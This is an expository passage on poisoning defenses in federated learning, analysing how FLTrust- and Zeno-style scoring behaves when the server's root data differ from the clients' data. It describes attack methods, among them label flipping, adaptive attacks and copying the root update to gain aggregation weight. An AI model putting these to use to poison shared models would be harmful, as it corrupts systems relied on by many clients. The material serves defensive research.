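# Mismatch between server root data and client data in federated poisoning defenses

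## How a server scores client updates with its own clean data

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that many participants, called clients, keep to themselves. Clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, called an update. The server then combines the updates. Because the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot check directly whether a client trained honestly. Some defenses therefore give the server a small, clean, labelled dataset of its own, called the root dataset, and score each client's update by how well it fits those examples. The scores are useful only if the root dataset resembles the clients' data, and often it does not.

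### One round of training, and how a client can poison it

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. In each round of training, the server sends the current parameters, a vector $w$, to all clients or a random selection of them. Client $i$ starts from $w$, runs one or more steps of gradient descent on its own data to get parameters $w_i$, and returns the client update $g_i = w_i - w$. The server merges the client updates into a global update $g$ and moves the model to $w + \alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. In FedAvg, the standard merging rule, $g$ is the average of the client updates, weighted by the number of examples each client holds.

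An attacker who controls some of the clients can replace an honest $g_i$ with any vector, called a poisoned update. The attacker may corrupt the training data, for instance by swapping labels, and let the client compute its update as usual, or may write the update directly. An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack makes the model give a chosen answer to chosen inputs, such as images that carry a particular logo, without lowering its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Plain averaging protects against neither, because one client can move the average to any value by sending a large enough vector.

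Earlier defenses compare clients' updates with each other. Krum keeps the update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. For each parameter, the median rule takes the middle of the clients' values, while the trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. All three rely on having many honest clients with fairly similar updates, so that poisoned updates stand out.

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) showed how to get around Byzantine-robust aggregation rules. Their attacker estimates which way the model would move without an attack, then crafts updates that push it the opposite way and still get past the rule in use. They tested a neural network trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST's training set, with 20 of 100 clients compromised and an attacker who saw only those 20 clients'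 data. The attack raised the error rate from 0.11 to 0.75 under Krum, from 0.06 to 0.28 under the median, and from 0.06 to 0.14 under the trimmed mean.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, attribute the weakness of rules that only compare clients' updates with one another to the lack of a "root of trust". Any client might be malicious, so the server has no trusted update to compare the others with. Differences among honest clients add to the problem because they spread out the honest updates, which leaves more room for a poisoned one. Fang and colleagues found that error rates under the trimmed mean and the median rose as they made the clients' data less alike, although the errors also rose somewhat without an attack. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, likewise attribute the poor performance of comparison-only rules on dissimilar data to natural divergence among honest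 clients.

### The trust score: agreement in direction

In FLTrust the service provider collects the root dataset by hand, and in most of the experiments it has just 100 examples. The server treats it the way a client treats local data. In every round it trains the current model on the root dataset and obtains an update of its own, the root update $g_0$. Each client update then receives a trust score, which is its cosine similarity with the root update, with negative values set to zero:

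$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A client update that points 90 degrees or more away from the root update therefore does not affect the model in that round.

The cosine ignores length, so an attacker could still send an update that points roughly the right way and is a thousand times too long. For this reason the server rescales every client update to the length of the root update before it averages them, using the trust scores as weights:

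$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_{j} TS_j}\ \sum_{i} TS_i \cdot \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\, g_i$$

In a toy example with two parameters, the root update is (1, 0), and clients A, B and C send (0.8, 0.6), (6, 8) and (−10, 0). Their cosines with the root update are 0.8, 0.6 and −1, so C gets a trust score of zero and is excluded. Rescaling leaves A unchanged and shrinks B to (0.6, 0.8). The weighted average is about (0.71, 0.69). Without rescaling, B's longer vector would have determined the result almost entirely. The average is about 44 degrees from the root update because the root update sets only the clients' weights and the length of the step, while the clients supply the direction.

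The rule lengthens short updates as well as shrinking long ones, on the intuition that short updates more often come from honest clients. It also drops FedAvg's weighting by amount of data, so a client with 400 examples and a client with 40 get the same weight if their updates make the same angle with the root update.

Cao and colleagues tested what each part of the rule contributes, using MNIST digits spread unevenly over the clients. The full rule gave an error rate of 0.05 without an attack. When they kept negative cosines, the error was 0.28 without an attack and about 0.90 under most attacks. When they dropped the rescaling, the model withstood every attack except one that inflates poisoned updates, which raised the error to 0.94. When they added the root update to the average with a trust score of 1, the error was 0.07 without an attack but 0.94 under an adaptive attack, which is designed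 with knowledge of the defense.

Training on the 100-example root dataset alone gave an error of 0.21. Part of the case for FLTrust is that the server can apparently use these examples to tell good updates from bad ones, even though they aren't enough to train a good model. On all six datasets in the study, with a fifth of the clients malicious, FLTrust's error under the untargeted attacks was at most 0.04 above FedAvg's error under no attack.

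### The loss score: effect on the root examples

The server can also skip the angles and simply try each update out. Write $L_0(w)$ for the loss of the model on the root dataset, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. The loss score of a client update is the drop in that number once the server applies the update:

$$s_i = L_0(w) - L_0(w + g_i)$$

If an update lowers the loss on the server's root data from 0.50 to 0.45, its score is 0.05. A negative score means the update made the model worse on that data. *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) ranks updates by this kind of score minus a penalty for the update's size. Fang and colleagues remove the updates that most worsen loss or accuracy on the server's data, which they call a validation dataset.

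To compute trust scores, the server trains once per round on the root dataset and then makes a quick comparison for each client. Loss scores need no training on the server, but it has to run the changed model on root examples once for every client. The two scores can disagree, because two updates may point in quite different directions yet lower the root loss by the same amount. In recent work that mixes the approaches, Li and colleagues multiply FLTrust's clipped cosine by a factor that shrinks when a client's model treats demographic groups unequally on data held by the server.

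Both formulas measure only how an update relates to the root examples, so the server has to infer from the scores whether a client is honest.

### Clients whose data differ

That inference would be fairly safe if all clients drew their examples from the same source, making the data independent and identically distributed (IID). McMahan and colleagues list non-IID data among the defining features of federated learning, because the data on one phone reflects its user's habits and does not represent the population. They note that if examples were assigned to clients at random, a client's own loss would equal the overall loss on average, but with non-IID data it can be an arbitrarily bad approximation. They treat differences in the amount of data per client as a separate property, called unbalanced data.

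Researchers usually have to create non-IID clients from a public dataset. Cao and colleagues use a scheme from Fang and colleagues. For a task with $M$ classes, they randomly split the clients into $M$ groups and pair each group with one class. A training example goes to the group paired with its class with probability $q$ and to each other group with probability $(1-q)/(M-1)$. Within a group, every client is equally likely to receive the example.

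With 10 classes and $q = 0.5$, the group for the digit 5 receives half of all the fives and about 5.6% of each other digit. MNIST has roughly 6,000 images per digit, so with 100 clients, each client in that group has about 300 fives and 33 images of every other digit, which makes about half of its images fives. At $q = 0.1$ every group receives the same share of each digit, so the data are IID, while at $q = 1$ each client has only one digit.

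The scheme changes only how often each class appears. Images of the digit five in one group look like those in any other, and clients hold similar amounts of data. One dataset in the FLTrust study did not need to be divided this way because it consists of motion-sensor readings from the phones of 30 real people, each treated as one client. In that dataset, the same activity can produce different signals across clients because people walk differently.

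### Clean data and representative data

FLTrust requires the root dataset to be clean, meaning that nobody has poisoned it. A provider can ensure this by paying trusted people to collect and label examples. Even if they do this carefully, the root dataset may have a different distribution from the clients' combined data, which would make it unrepresentative.

In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues sampled the root dataset uniformly from the clients' pooled clean examples and set it aside before training, so it was both clean and representative of the clients' data. A real server cannot do this, because federated learning is used when the server has no access to that pool. The strong results above come from this favourable setting.

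Root data can fall short of the clients' data in three respects:

- **Class mismatch** is a difference in class proportions. A root dataset of 100 digits with 60 ones in it has a class mismatch with clients among whose images ones make up a tenth.
- **Feature mismatch** is a difference in what the inputs look like within the same class. Wildlife monitoring, which Rassou (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, uses as a test case for a redesign of FLTrust, offers an easy illustration: a root dataset of zebras photographed by day would not look much like the zebras in a client's infrared pictures taken at night.
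- **Size mismatch** means that the root dataset is so much smaller than the clients' data that chance shapes it. A uniform sample of 100 digits has ten sevens on average, but the standard deviation is three, so a sample with only six or seven of them is nothing unusual.

Clean root data can still differ from client data, as an example from Cao and colleagues shows. They write that Google enlists its employees to type on Gboard, its phone keyboard, to create the root dataset for next-word prediction. The text is clean in the required sense, and it needs no manual labeling because the next word typed is the label. But Google's employees presumably write about different things, and in different words, than the public using Gboard, which has over a billion installs.

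Google's published work on Gboard does not measure that particular gap, but *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) measures a milder one. The server's text came from ordinary users who had agreed to share snippets, yet it still differed from the text on the phones. The snippets were short phrases typed in Google's own apps, and 35% of them were web input, compared with 5% on the phones. Google's researchers trained one model on the server's text and another of the same design on the phones. On the server's text, the server-trained model's first guess at the next word was right 16.5% of the time, and the federated model's 16.4%. On the phones' text, the federated model led by 15.8% to 15.0%. A server that compared the two models on its own text would therefore have rated them about equal. The difference on the phones' text is small, however, the error ranges just touch,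 and the training methods were not quite the same. The experiment also did not involve an attack.

This kind of gap is to be expected in federated learning. According to McMahan and colleagues, one sign that a problem suits federated learning is that data from real devices are better than the proxy data in the data center, and they note that chat messages are written differently from Wikipedia. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), Google's account of its production system, also recommends the method when data on the devices are more relevant than data on servers. A provider that already had excellent root data would have less need for the clients. Li and colleagues add that one server often cannot collect enough clean data. In their experiments, the server holds 1% of the original training data and generates synthetic records amounting to another 4%.

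FLTrust's theorem bounds the distance between the trained model and the best possible one, assuming that the root dataset and every client's dataset are independent samples from the same distribution. Real clients violate that assumption, and so do the clients in most of FLTrust's experiments. At $q = 0.5$, a uniformly sampled root dataset matches the clients' pooled data but not the data of any individual client. About a tenth of the root dataset's digits are fives, for example, while fives make up half the data of an honest client in the group for that digit. The theorem does not cover this case, so the evidence that FLTrust works in it is experimental.

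## What mismatch does to scores based on update direction

In FLTrust, Cao and colleagues keep the root update out of the average that moves the model, partly because a small root dataset may not have the same distribution as the training data. Mismatch can still affect the model because the clients' weights and the length of each step depend on the root update. Rassou warns that FLTrust may give an honest update too little weight simply because the client's data differ from the server's.

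### A toy model with ten classes

The toy model is an original illustration, not a published result. It uses a linear softmax classifier, which multiplies an input's features by a matrix of weights to get one score per class and then turns the scores into probabilities. At the start it gives each of the $M$ classes the same probability, $1/M$. A gradient step on examples of class $c$ then strengthens the link between their features and class $c$, and weakens the link between those features and every other class. If $\varphi_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, $e_c$ is the vector with a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones, the step is proportional to

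$$G_c = \left(e_c - \tfrac{1}{M}\mathbf{1}\right)\varphi_c^\top$$

Let $p_{ic}$ be the fraction of client $i$'s data in class $c$, and let $r_c$ be the fraction of the root dataset in class $c$. After one step, client $i$'s update is proportional to $\sum_c p_{ic}G_c$, and the root update is proportional to $\sum_c r_c G_c$.

This mixing rule also holds beyond the toy model. Bao and He (2022) prove in *BOBA* that a client's expected gradient is the average of the class gradients weighted by the client's class proportions. Their result applies to any model, provided that inputs of a given class follow the same distribution on all clients. The angles between the class gradients vary from model to model.

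The simplest case has average feature vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The $G_c$ are then also at right angles and equally long, and everything about the features cancels out of the cosine:

$$\cos(g_i, g_0) = \frac{\sum_c p_{ic}\, r_c}{\|p_i\|\,\|r\|}$$

In this case the trust score is just the cosine between two lists of class proportions.

With ten classes and FLTrust's usual client split, $q = 0.5$, half of each client's data comes from one class and about 5.6% from each of the others. If the root dataset is balanced, every client gets a trust score of 0.60. No client's data matches the root data closely, but all clients differ from it by the same amount, so their weights stay equal.

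If 80% of the root dataset comes from class 1 and the rest is spread evenly over the other nine classes, clients rich in class 1 get a trust score of 0.97 and the others get 0.15. The clients rich in class 1 then hold 41% of the weight, although they are a tenth of the total.

The model's effective training data is less skewed than the root dataset, which is 80% class 1, because even the favoured clients hold plenty of data from other classes. In the weighted average, class 1 counts for about 24% and every other class for about 8.5%, compared with 10% each under equal weights.

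These figures also apply only to the first step. As the model learns a class, its errors on that class shrink, and so does the class's contribution to every update. Suppose the errors on class 1 have fallen to a tenth of those on the other classes. The remaining fifth of the root dataset then has much more influence on the direction of the root update. The trust scores become 0.83 and 0.39, and the favoured tenth of clients holds 19% of the weight instead of 41%. So training partly corrects for a lopsided root dataset, as long as the dataset contains some examples of every class.

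### When classes share features

Real classes share features, so their average feature vectors usually overlap. These vectors cannot point in opposing directions when the features are pixel brightness or the outputs of ReLU units, a standard component of image networks, because those values are never negative. Even a bias term creates some overlap, since it acts as a feature that equals 1 for every input.

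Let $s$ be the inner product between the average feature vectors of any two classes, still with length 1. For two different classes,

$$\langle G_c, G_{c'}\rangle = -\frac{s}{M}$$

The minus sign comes from competition between classes. Training on examples of the digit 1 raises the score for "1" and lowers the score for "7" on every feature the two digits share, and training on examples of 7 does the reverse. If a client and the root dataset have no class in common, every term in their inner product is negative. FLTrust then gives zero weight to an honest client that may hold the only examples of its class.

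If the root dataset contains only ones, the client has only sevens, and $s = 0.5$, the cosine between their updates is about −0.06. The updates are then about 93 degrees apart, just past FLTrust's cutoff of 90. Because updates are computed from random batches of examples, such a client would sometimes fall within the cutoff by chance and receive a small weight.

Overlap also hurts clients that share classes with the root dataset. With $s = 0.5$ and the 80% root dataset, clients rich in class 1 get a trust score of 0.98 and the others get 0.04, so the clients rich in class 1 hold 76% of the weight despite being a tenth of the total. Once $s$ exceeds about 0.63, the other nine tenths get a trust score of zero, although 5.6% of their data comes from class 1 and the root dataset contains some examples of their own main class. These figures are again for the first step.

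### What attackers gain

FLTrust divides each trust score by the sum of all trust scores. When honest clients' scores fall, an attacker's share of the weight rises without any change in what the attacker sends. If $m$ malicious clients each have trust score $T$, their share is

$$\frac{mT}{mT + \sum_{i\ \text{honest}} TS_i}$$

The same denominator appears in the adaptive attack that Cao and colleagues designed against their own defense. In that attack, the attacker knows the cosine similarity between each honest client's update and the root update.

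Suppose that 20 of 100 clients are malicious, spread evenly over the ten groups, and that each has a trust score fixed at 0.5. The table gives the toy model's results at the first step.

| Class 1 in root dataset | Feature overlap $s$ | Trust score, clients rich in class 1 | Trust score, other honest clients | Attackers' share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 17% |
| 80% | 0 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 35% |
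| 10% | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 21% |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 49% |

Without overlap, the lopsided root dataset doubles the attackers' share. With overlap, a fifth of the clients controls about half of the update.

A trust score of 0.5 leaves an attacker considerable freedom. An update with this score is at a 60-degree angle to the root update, so the component perpendicular to the root update has 87% of the malicious update's length. The attacker can point that component in any perpendicular direction.

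With mismatched root data, an attacker may be able to bias the model just by sending an exact copy of the root update, which gets the maximum score of 1. If the root dataset is representative, the copy is a useful contribution and the attack fails. With the 80% root dataset and no overlap, 20 copies receive 51% of the weight and pull the model towards class 1. The attacker has to know or estimate the root update to do this, and the full-knowledge attacker in the FLTrust study knows its direction.

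### The root update's length sets the step

Because of FLTrust's rescaling, the combined update cannot be longer than the root update, however much the clients still have to teach the model.

The length of the root update depends on how badly the model does on the root examples. If the root dataset in the toy model has only one class, and the model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes, the length of the root update is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the root class. When $p$ rises from 0.10 to 0.99, the root update becomes 90 times shorter. A client with data from other classes may still send a long update because the model still gets its examples wrong, but the server shrinks that update to the length of the root update.

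This suggests that training may stall before the model has learned the clients' data if the model can fit the root dataset quickly. Cao and colleagues do not discuss such a stall, which is inferred from the formula, but one of their results is consistent with it. With IID clients, no attack and a root dataset drawn from a single class, the error rate was 0.34, compared with 0.04 for a representative root dataset. Unequal weights are an unlikely explanation, because IID clients send similar updates and it matters little which of them get more weight. Shrinking steps could explain the higher error, but so could trust scores falling to zero for all clients. The study reports no measurements of the root update's length that would distinguish between these two explanations.

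The learning rate did not compensate in those experiments, since it stayed constant on five of the six datasets. However, a small root dataset does not by itself stall training. With 100 representative examples and $q = 0.5$, FLTrust reduced the training error on MNIST about as fast as FedAvg did. The server also restarts from the current global model in every round, so its own training on the root examples does not accumulate, and the global model can fit them only as fast as the clients' combined updates allow.

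Conversely, the root examples may be hard to fit for reasons unrelated to the clients' data. The root update then stays large, and the model keeps taking large steps when it should be converging.

The evidence of a stall is better for a related defense that scores clients by loss. In *Trial and Trust*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) point out that if every client's gradient raises the loss on the server's data, all clients get zero weight and training stops, even with no attacker. They let client weights from earlier rounds carry over to make training more stable.

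FLTrust's formula is undefined when every trust score is zero, because the server would have to divide by zero, so an implementation needs a fallback. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a study of attacks on federated fine-tuning, the server applies the root update in such a round. That is reasonable there, because the root dataset has 100 images from each of ten classes and comes from the data on which the provider first trained the model. With a mismatched root dataset, the same fallback would train the model directly on the wrong distribution whenever no client update agreed with the root update.

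### What FLTrust's proof covers

Cao and colleagues back up their experiments with a theorem, and the first step of its proof, Lemma 1, makes no assumption about where the root data come from. In the theorem, as in the experiments, every client takes one gradient step per round, so the proof can work with gradients instead of updates. Let $\nabla F(w)$ be the gradient of the expected loss on the clients' data, which the server would ideally follow. Write $g_0$ for the root gradient and $g$ for the combined gradient after scoring and rescaling. Lemma 1 states that

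$$\|g - \nabla F(w)\| \le 3\,\|g_0 - \nabla F(w)\| + 2\,\|\nabla F(w)\|$$

The argument is purely geometric. After rescaling, all accepted gradients have length $\|g_0\|$, so their weighted average has length at most $\|g_0\|$ and lies within $2\|g_0\|$ of $g_0$. The lemma then follows from the triangle inequality. It holds for any number of malicious clients and any root dataset, as long as at least one client has a positive score.

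This bound is fairly weak, however. Even with a perfect root gradient, the second term allows an error twice as long as the true gradient, which is enough to reverse it. The rule itself prevents a reversal in that case, because every accepted gradient lies within 90 degrees of $g_0$. Using this fact lowers the factor of 2 in that term to $\sqrt2$, which still allows a full-length step at right angles to the true gradient.

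Mismatch enters through the first term, the error of the root gradient. That error has two parts:

$$g_0 - \nabla F(w) = \underbrace{\big(g_0 - \mathbb{E}[g_0]\big)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[g_0] - \nabla F(w)\big)}_{\text{bias}}$$

Collecting more root examples from the same source reduces the sampling error, which comes from having a limited number of them. It does not reduce the bias, because the bias comes from collecting them from the wrong distribution.

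In the toy model without overlap, the true gradient has length 0.3 at the start. A root dataset of 100 examples from a balanced source has a typical sampling error of 0.09, counting only chance variation in the class proportions. With 400 examples, this falls to 0.045. The root dataset with 80% of one class has a bias of 0.7 at any size, more than twice the length of the true gradient. With this bias, the Lemma 1 bound on the combined gradient's error is 2.7. The actual error without attackers is about 0.26, so the lemma's worst case is far from what honest clients would produce.

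Cao and colleagues bound only the sampling error. Their Lemma 4 relies on the theorem's assumption of a single distribution for all datasets, which sets the bias to zero. Under that assumption, the error of the root gradient is, with high probability, at most

$$8\Delta_2\,\|w - w^*\| + 4\Delta_1$$

where $w^*$ is the best possible model. Both $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ fall roughly as one over the square root of the root dataset's size, so halving them takes about four times as many examples. They also grow with the square root of the number of parameters, and the network in the digit experiments has more than 100,000. With mismatched root data, the length of the bias has to be added to this bound.

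Theorem 1 combines these pieces over $t$ rounds:

$$\|w^t - w^*\| \le (1-\rho)^t\,\|w^0 - w^*\| + \frac{12\alpha\Delta_1}{\rho}$$

$$\rho = 1 - \left(\sqrt{1 - \frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\alpha\Delta_2 + 2\alpha L\right)$$

The theorem assumes that the expected loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least $\mu$ in every direction and it has a single lowest point. The curvature is also at most $L$, so $\mu \le L$. Five of the six experiments trained neural networks, which do not meet this assumption. The sixth used logistic regression, which comes closer because its loss is convex.

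The theorem gives no long-run limit on the error, even for a representative root dataset, because $1 - \rho$ cannot be below 1. If it were, the first term would vanish over time and leave an error that depends on the size of the root dataset. The proof sets the learning rate to $\alpha = \mu/(2L^2)$, which makes $2\alpha L$ equal to $\mu/L$. The square root plus $\mu/L$ is greater than 1 for every $\mu$ between 0 and $L$. With $\mu = L/2$, for instance, the sum is about 1.47, so the bound grows by nearly half in every round. Other learning rates do not help, and neither does replacing the 2 in Lemma 1 by $\sqrt2$ at the proof's learning rate.

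FLTrust may still converge under mismatch, but the proof doesn't establish that it does. In each round, the combined gradient is still guaranteed to be no longer than the root gradient and never to point against it. If the server computes $g_0$ on the whole root dataset, a small enough step will lower the loss on that dataset, whatever the attackers send. Whether it also lowers the loss on the clients' data depends on how close the root gradient is to the true gradient on that data. The root gradient is certain to point within 90 degrees of the true gradient if the difference between them is shorter than the true gradient. This may well hold early in training, when the true gradient is long. Near the best model for the clients' data, the true gradient shrinks towards zero, so a bias that stays the same size will eventually exceed it.

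Bao and He bound the distance to the best model when the loss is strongly convex and the gradient error can be as large as $\Delta$ in every round. As training continues, the bound falls quickly at first and then levels off, at about $2\Delta/\mu$ when $\mu$ is much smaller than $L$.

### Later theory with biased server data

Molodtsov and colleagues criticise FLTrust's theory for assuming homogeneous data in a method meant for federated learning. In their own analysis, the server is like one honest client, with $N$ examples from a distribution that may differ from everyone else's. Their clients earn weight by lowering the loss on those examples, so the result does not apply to trust scores, but it separates the two kinds of error neatly. After terms that vanish with more rounds and smaller steps, the bound on the average squared gradient of the overall loss still contains

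$$3\delta_1 + 4\zeta(N)$$

The term $\zeta(N)$ is the sampling error, which falls roughly as $1/N$. This agrees with FLTrust's square-root rate because the bound here is on squared lengths. The constant $\delta_1$ measures how far an honest client's gradient can be from the average, and adding server data does not remove it. The proof for the main method needs a convex loss, but the proof for a variant that searches for the best weights in each round does not.

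A result for scores based on direction came in Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*. Most of the paper concerns compressing the clients' messages, but the analysis also works without compression. A client's score is the inner product of its gradient with the server's gradient, minus a penalty for length. An explicit assumption limits the mismatch. Let $f$ be the average loss of the honest clients, $f_0$ the loss on the server's data, and $b(x)$ the difference between their gradients at $x$. The assumption is that

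$$\|b(x)\|^2 \le \eta_1\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 + \eta_0, \qquad 0 \le \eta_1 < 1$$

The part of the mismatch that shrinks along with the true gradient goes into $\eta_1$, and the part that remains goes into $\eta_0$. Without compression, the average squared gradient over all rounds is at most a term that vanishes with more rounds, a term that vanishes with smaller steps, and

$$\frac{2\eta_0}{1-\eta_1}$$

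Neither longer training nor smaller steps reduce this last term. The theorem does not assume convexity and holds even if only one client is honest, although progress is slower with fewer honest clients. If $\eta_0$ is zero, the server's gradient always points within 90 degrees of the true gradient, and mismatch slows training but leaves no permanent error.

The toy model gives an idea of how much mismatch makes this guarantee uninformative. Without feature overlap, the squared length of the true gradient is 0.09 at the start of training. If 80% of the root dataset comes from one class, the last term is at least 0.98, so the bound allows gradients far larger than the initial one. The bound is uninformative in this way whenever one class makes up more than 40% of the root dataset. Below 40%, it can still be informative, depending on how the mismatch changes as the true gradient shrinks.

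The guarantee does not apply to FLTrust, which rescales client gradients to the length of the server's gradient, because Shestakov and colleagues do not rescale them. Their penalty has a similar effect, though. With step size $\gamma$ and smoothness constant $L$, and again ignoring compression, a client's gradient can get a positive score only if it is shorter than $2\|\nabla f_0(x)\|/(L\gamma)$. This limit falls towards zero as the model fits the server's data, and if no client's gradient is below it, the rule leaves the model unchanged for that round.

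## What mismatch does to scores based on loss or accuracy

For small updates, a loss score measures almost the same quantity that the trust score uses, but also reflects the update's length, even though it looks like a more direct test of the update's usefulness than an angle. It also covers only the classes in the root dataset.

### The main rules

In Zeno, the server draws a batch of root examples only after all updates have arrived, so attackers cannot tailor their updates to the batch. Each client's score is the loss score $s_i$ minus a length penalty of $\lambda\|g_i\|^2$. The server sorts the $m$ clients by score, discards the $b$ lowest and averages the updates from the rest. It must choose $b$ in advance, and $b$ must be at least the number of malicious clients. Xie and colleagues used batches of four examples in their main experiments.

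Fang and colleagues start from an existing rule, such as the median or Krum. For each client, the server computes one global model with that client's update and another without it. The client's loss impact is the root loss with the update minus the root loss without it. The server removes the $c$ clients with the largest loss impact, where $c$ is an assumed upper limit on the number of attackers, and applies the existing rule to the rest. A second version uses the error rate instead of the loss, and a third removes every client that either version would remove.

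If the existing rule is a plain average of $n$ clients, the loss impact of client $i$ is approximately $(\bar s - s_i)/(n-1)$, where $s_i$ is the client's loss score without a penalty and $\bar s$ is the average of these scores over all clients. For small updates, removing the clients with the largest loss impacts is therefore the same as removing those with the lowest loss scores. This does not hold for Krum, which keeps a single update, so leaving out any other client often changes nothing.

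### How loss scores relate to direction

For a small update, the change in root loss is nearly linear:

$$s_i = L_0(w)-L_0(w+g_i) \approx -\langle \nabla L_0(w),\, g_i\rangle$$

If the server takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the whole root dataset, the root update is $g_0=-\eta\nabla L_0(w)$, so

$$s_i \approx \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\eta} = \frac{\|g_0\|}{\eta}\,\|g_i\|\cos(g_i,g_0)$$

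The fraction in front is the same for all clients, so the ranking depends on the cosine times the update's length. A small update that points more than 90 degrees away from the root update gets a negative score, whereas FLTrust would give it a trust score of zero. Class mismatch changes the root update's direction in the same way for both kinds of score.

In *Zeno++* (2019), a version for clients that report at different times, Xie and colleagues use this approximation deliberately because it saves the server from testing every update on its data. They also rescale each client's gradient to the length of the server's gradient $v$. With step size $\gamma$, penalty $\rho$ and tolerance $\epsilon$, their acceptance test then becomes a cutoff on the cosine between the client's gradient and $v$:

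$$\cos \ge \frac{\rho}{\gamma}-\frac{\epsilon}{\|v\|^2}$$

Their settings make the right-hand side $0.02 - 0.1/\|v\|^2$. When $v$ is long, this is close to FLTrust's 90-degree cutoff. Once the model fits the server's data well enough for $\|v\|^2$ to fall below about 0.098, every gradient passes, even one pointing directly opposite to $v$. The rescaled gradients are short by then, which limits the damage per step.

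The convergence theorem for Zeno++ accounts for mismatch with $V_3$, a limit on the expected squared difference between the server's gradient and the true one. The bound includes $V_3$ multiplied by $\sqrt\gamma/\alpha$, where $\gamma$ is the step size and $\alpha$ is a free constant, so smaller steps shrink the mismatch term. But the theorem also requires a penalty $\rho$ of at least $\alpha\sqrt\gamma\,V_1/V_2$, where $V_1$ is an upper limit on squared gradient lengths and $V_2$ is a lower limit for the server's gradient. With small enough steps, this requirement pushes the cutoff above 1 and no gradient can pass. For any gradient to pass, $\sqrt\gamma/\alpha$ must be at least $V_1/(V_2+\epsilon)$. The proof then bounds the average squared gradient by a value of at least $V_1/2$, which adds little to the maximum of $V_1$ that the theorem already assumes.

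### Long updates

Zeno and the rules from Fang and colleagues do not rescale updates, so length matters. In the earlier two-parameter example, the root update was (1, 0), and clients A and B sent (0.8, 0.6) and (6, 8). FLTrust gives A the higher trust score. The linear approximation of the loss score favours B, by 6 to 0.8. For such a long update the approximation fails, though, because the loss curves. If the curvature is $h$ in every direction,

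$$s_i = \|\nabla L_0(w)\|\,\|g_i\|\cos(g_i,g_0) - \frac h2\|g_i\|^2$$

With $h$ and the gradient's length both equal to 1, A scores 0.3 and B scores −44.

An update scores below zero once it is longer than $2\|\nabla L_0(w)\|\cos(g_i,g_0)/h$. This limit is lower for clients whose data differ from the root data, because their cosines are smaller. In the toy model with ten classes, a root dataset with 80% of one class gave cosines of 0.97 for clients rich in that class and 0.15 for the others, so the others' updates score below zero at about a sixth of the length.

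Honest clients also send updates of different lengths, since a client with more data usually takes more steps. *VARS-FL* (Lakas and Ferrag, 2026) uses a loss score to choose which clients take part in training an intrusion detector. Its clients hold between 426 and 5,152 examples. With three passes over the data in batches of 256, the smallest client takes 6 steps per round and the largest 63.

### A class that the root dataset lacks

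The toy model shows what happens to an honest client whose class is missing from the root data. At the start, the model gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, so the loss is $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$ on every example. Suppose all examples of a digit have the same feature vector, with length 1 and an inner product of 0.5 with the vectors of other digits. The honest client has only sevens and takes one gradient step of size 1. The loss becomes

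$$\ln(1+9e^{-1}) \approx 1.461 \ \text{ on sevens}, \qquad \ln(9+e^{0.5}) \approx 2.365 \ \text{ on every other digit}$$

The model has become much better at recognizing sevens and slightly worse at recognizing other digits, because it now predicts "seven" more often. Testing it on a root dataset without sevens shows only the decline on the other digits.

The table compares this client with one that sends a zero vector and with an attacker that takes the same step after relabelling its sevens as ones. Both root datasets are balanced across the digits they include.

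| What the client sends | Change in loss on sevens | Loss score, root data without sevens | Loss score, root data with all digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step on correctly labelled sevens | −0.84 | −0.063 | +0.028 |
| Zero vector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step on sevens labelled as ones | +0.16 | −0.007 | −0.022 |

The scores rank the clients correctly when the root data contains all ten digits. Without sevens, the honest client ranks last, below both the attacker and the client that contributed nothing. The attacker scores fairly well because its update makes the model more likely to answer "one", which helps on the root dataset's ones, and the score can't measure the harm to sevens because the root dataset has none. If ones made up more than about 13% of this root dataset, the attacker's score would be positive.

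The honest client gets a positive score only if sevens make up at least about 7% of the root data, whatever the mix of other digits. If sevens shared no features with the other digits, the client's step would leave the loss on those digits unchanged. It would then tie with the zero vector on those digits, and Zeno's length penalty would push its score below the zero vector's.

Clients with some of every digit do better, but the gap between clients is still wide. In FLTrust's usual split, half of a client's data comes from one digit. When the root data has no sevens, clients whose data is half sevens score 0.0005 after the same kind of step, and all other clients score 0.046.

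### Discarding a fixed number of clients

A low score is more serious under a rule that discards a fixed number of clients. Suppose each of 100 clients has images of only one digit, with ten clients per digit, and the server discards the 20 lowest scorers using root data without sevens. Even with no attackers, it discards all ten clients that have sevens, and the model gets no training on sevens that round. With FLTrust's usual split, the other clients still have some sevens, but their share of the training data falls from 10% to 5.6%.

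When honest clients rank at the bottom, the server also discards fewer attackers. Suppose 20 of the 100 single-digit clients are malicious, two per digit, which leaves eight honest clients with sevens. If all the attackers send the update for sevens labelled as ones, the server discards those eight honest clients and only 12 of the attackers. The other eight attackers remain in the average, and every seven that still influences the model has the wrong label.

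A larger $b$ would remove those attackers at the cost of more honest clients. For clients with different data, the bound that Xie and colleagues prove for Zeno contains

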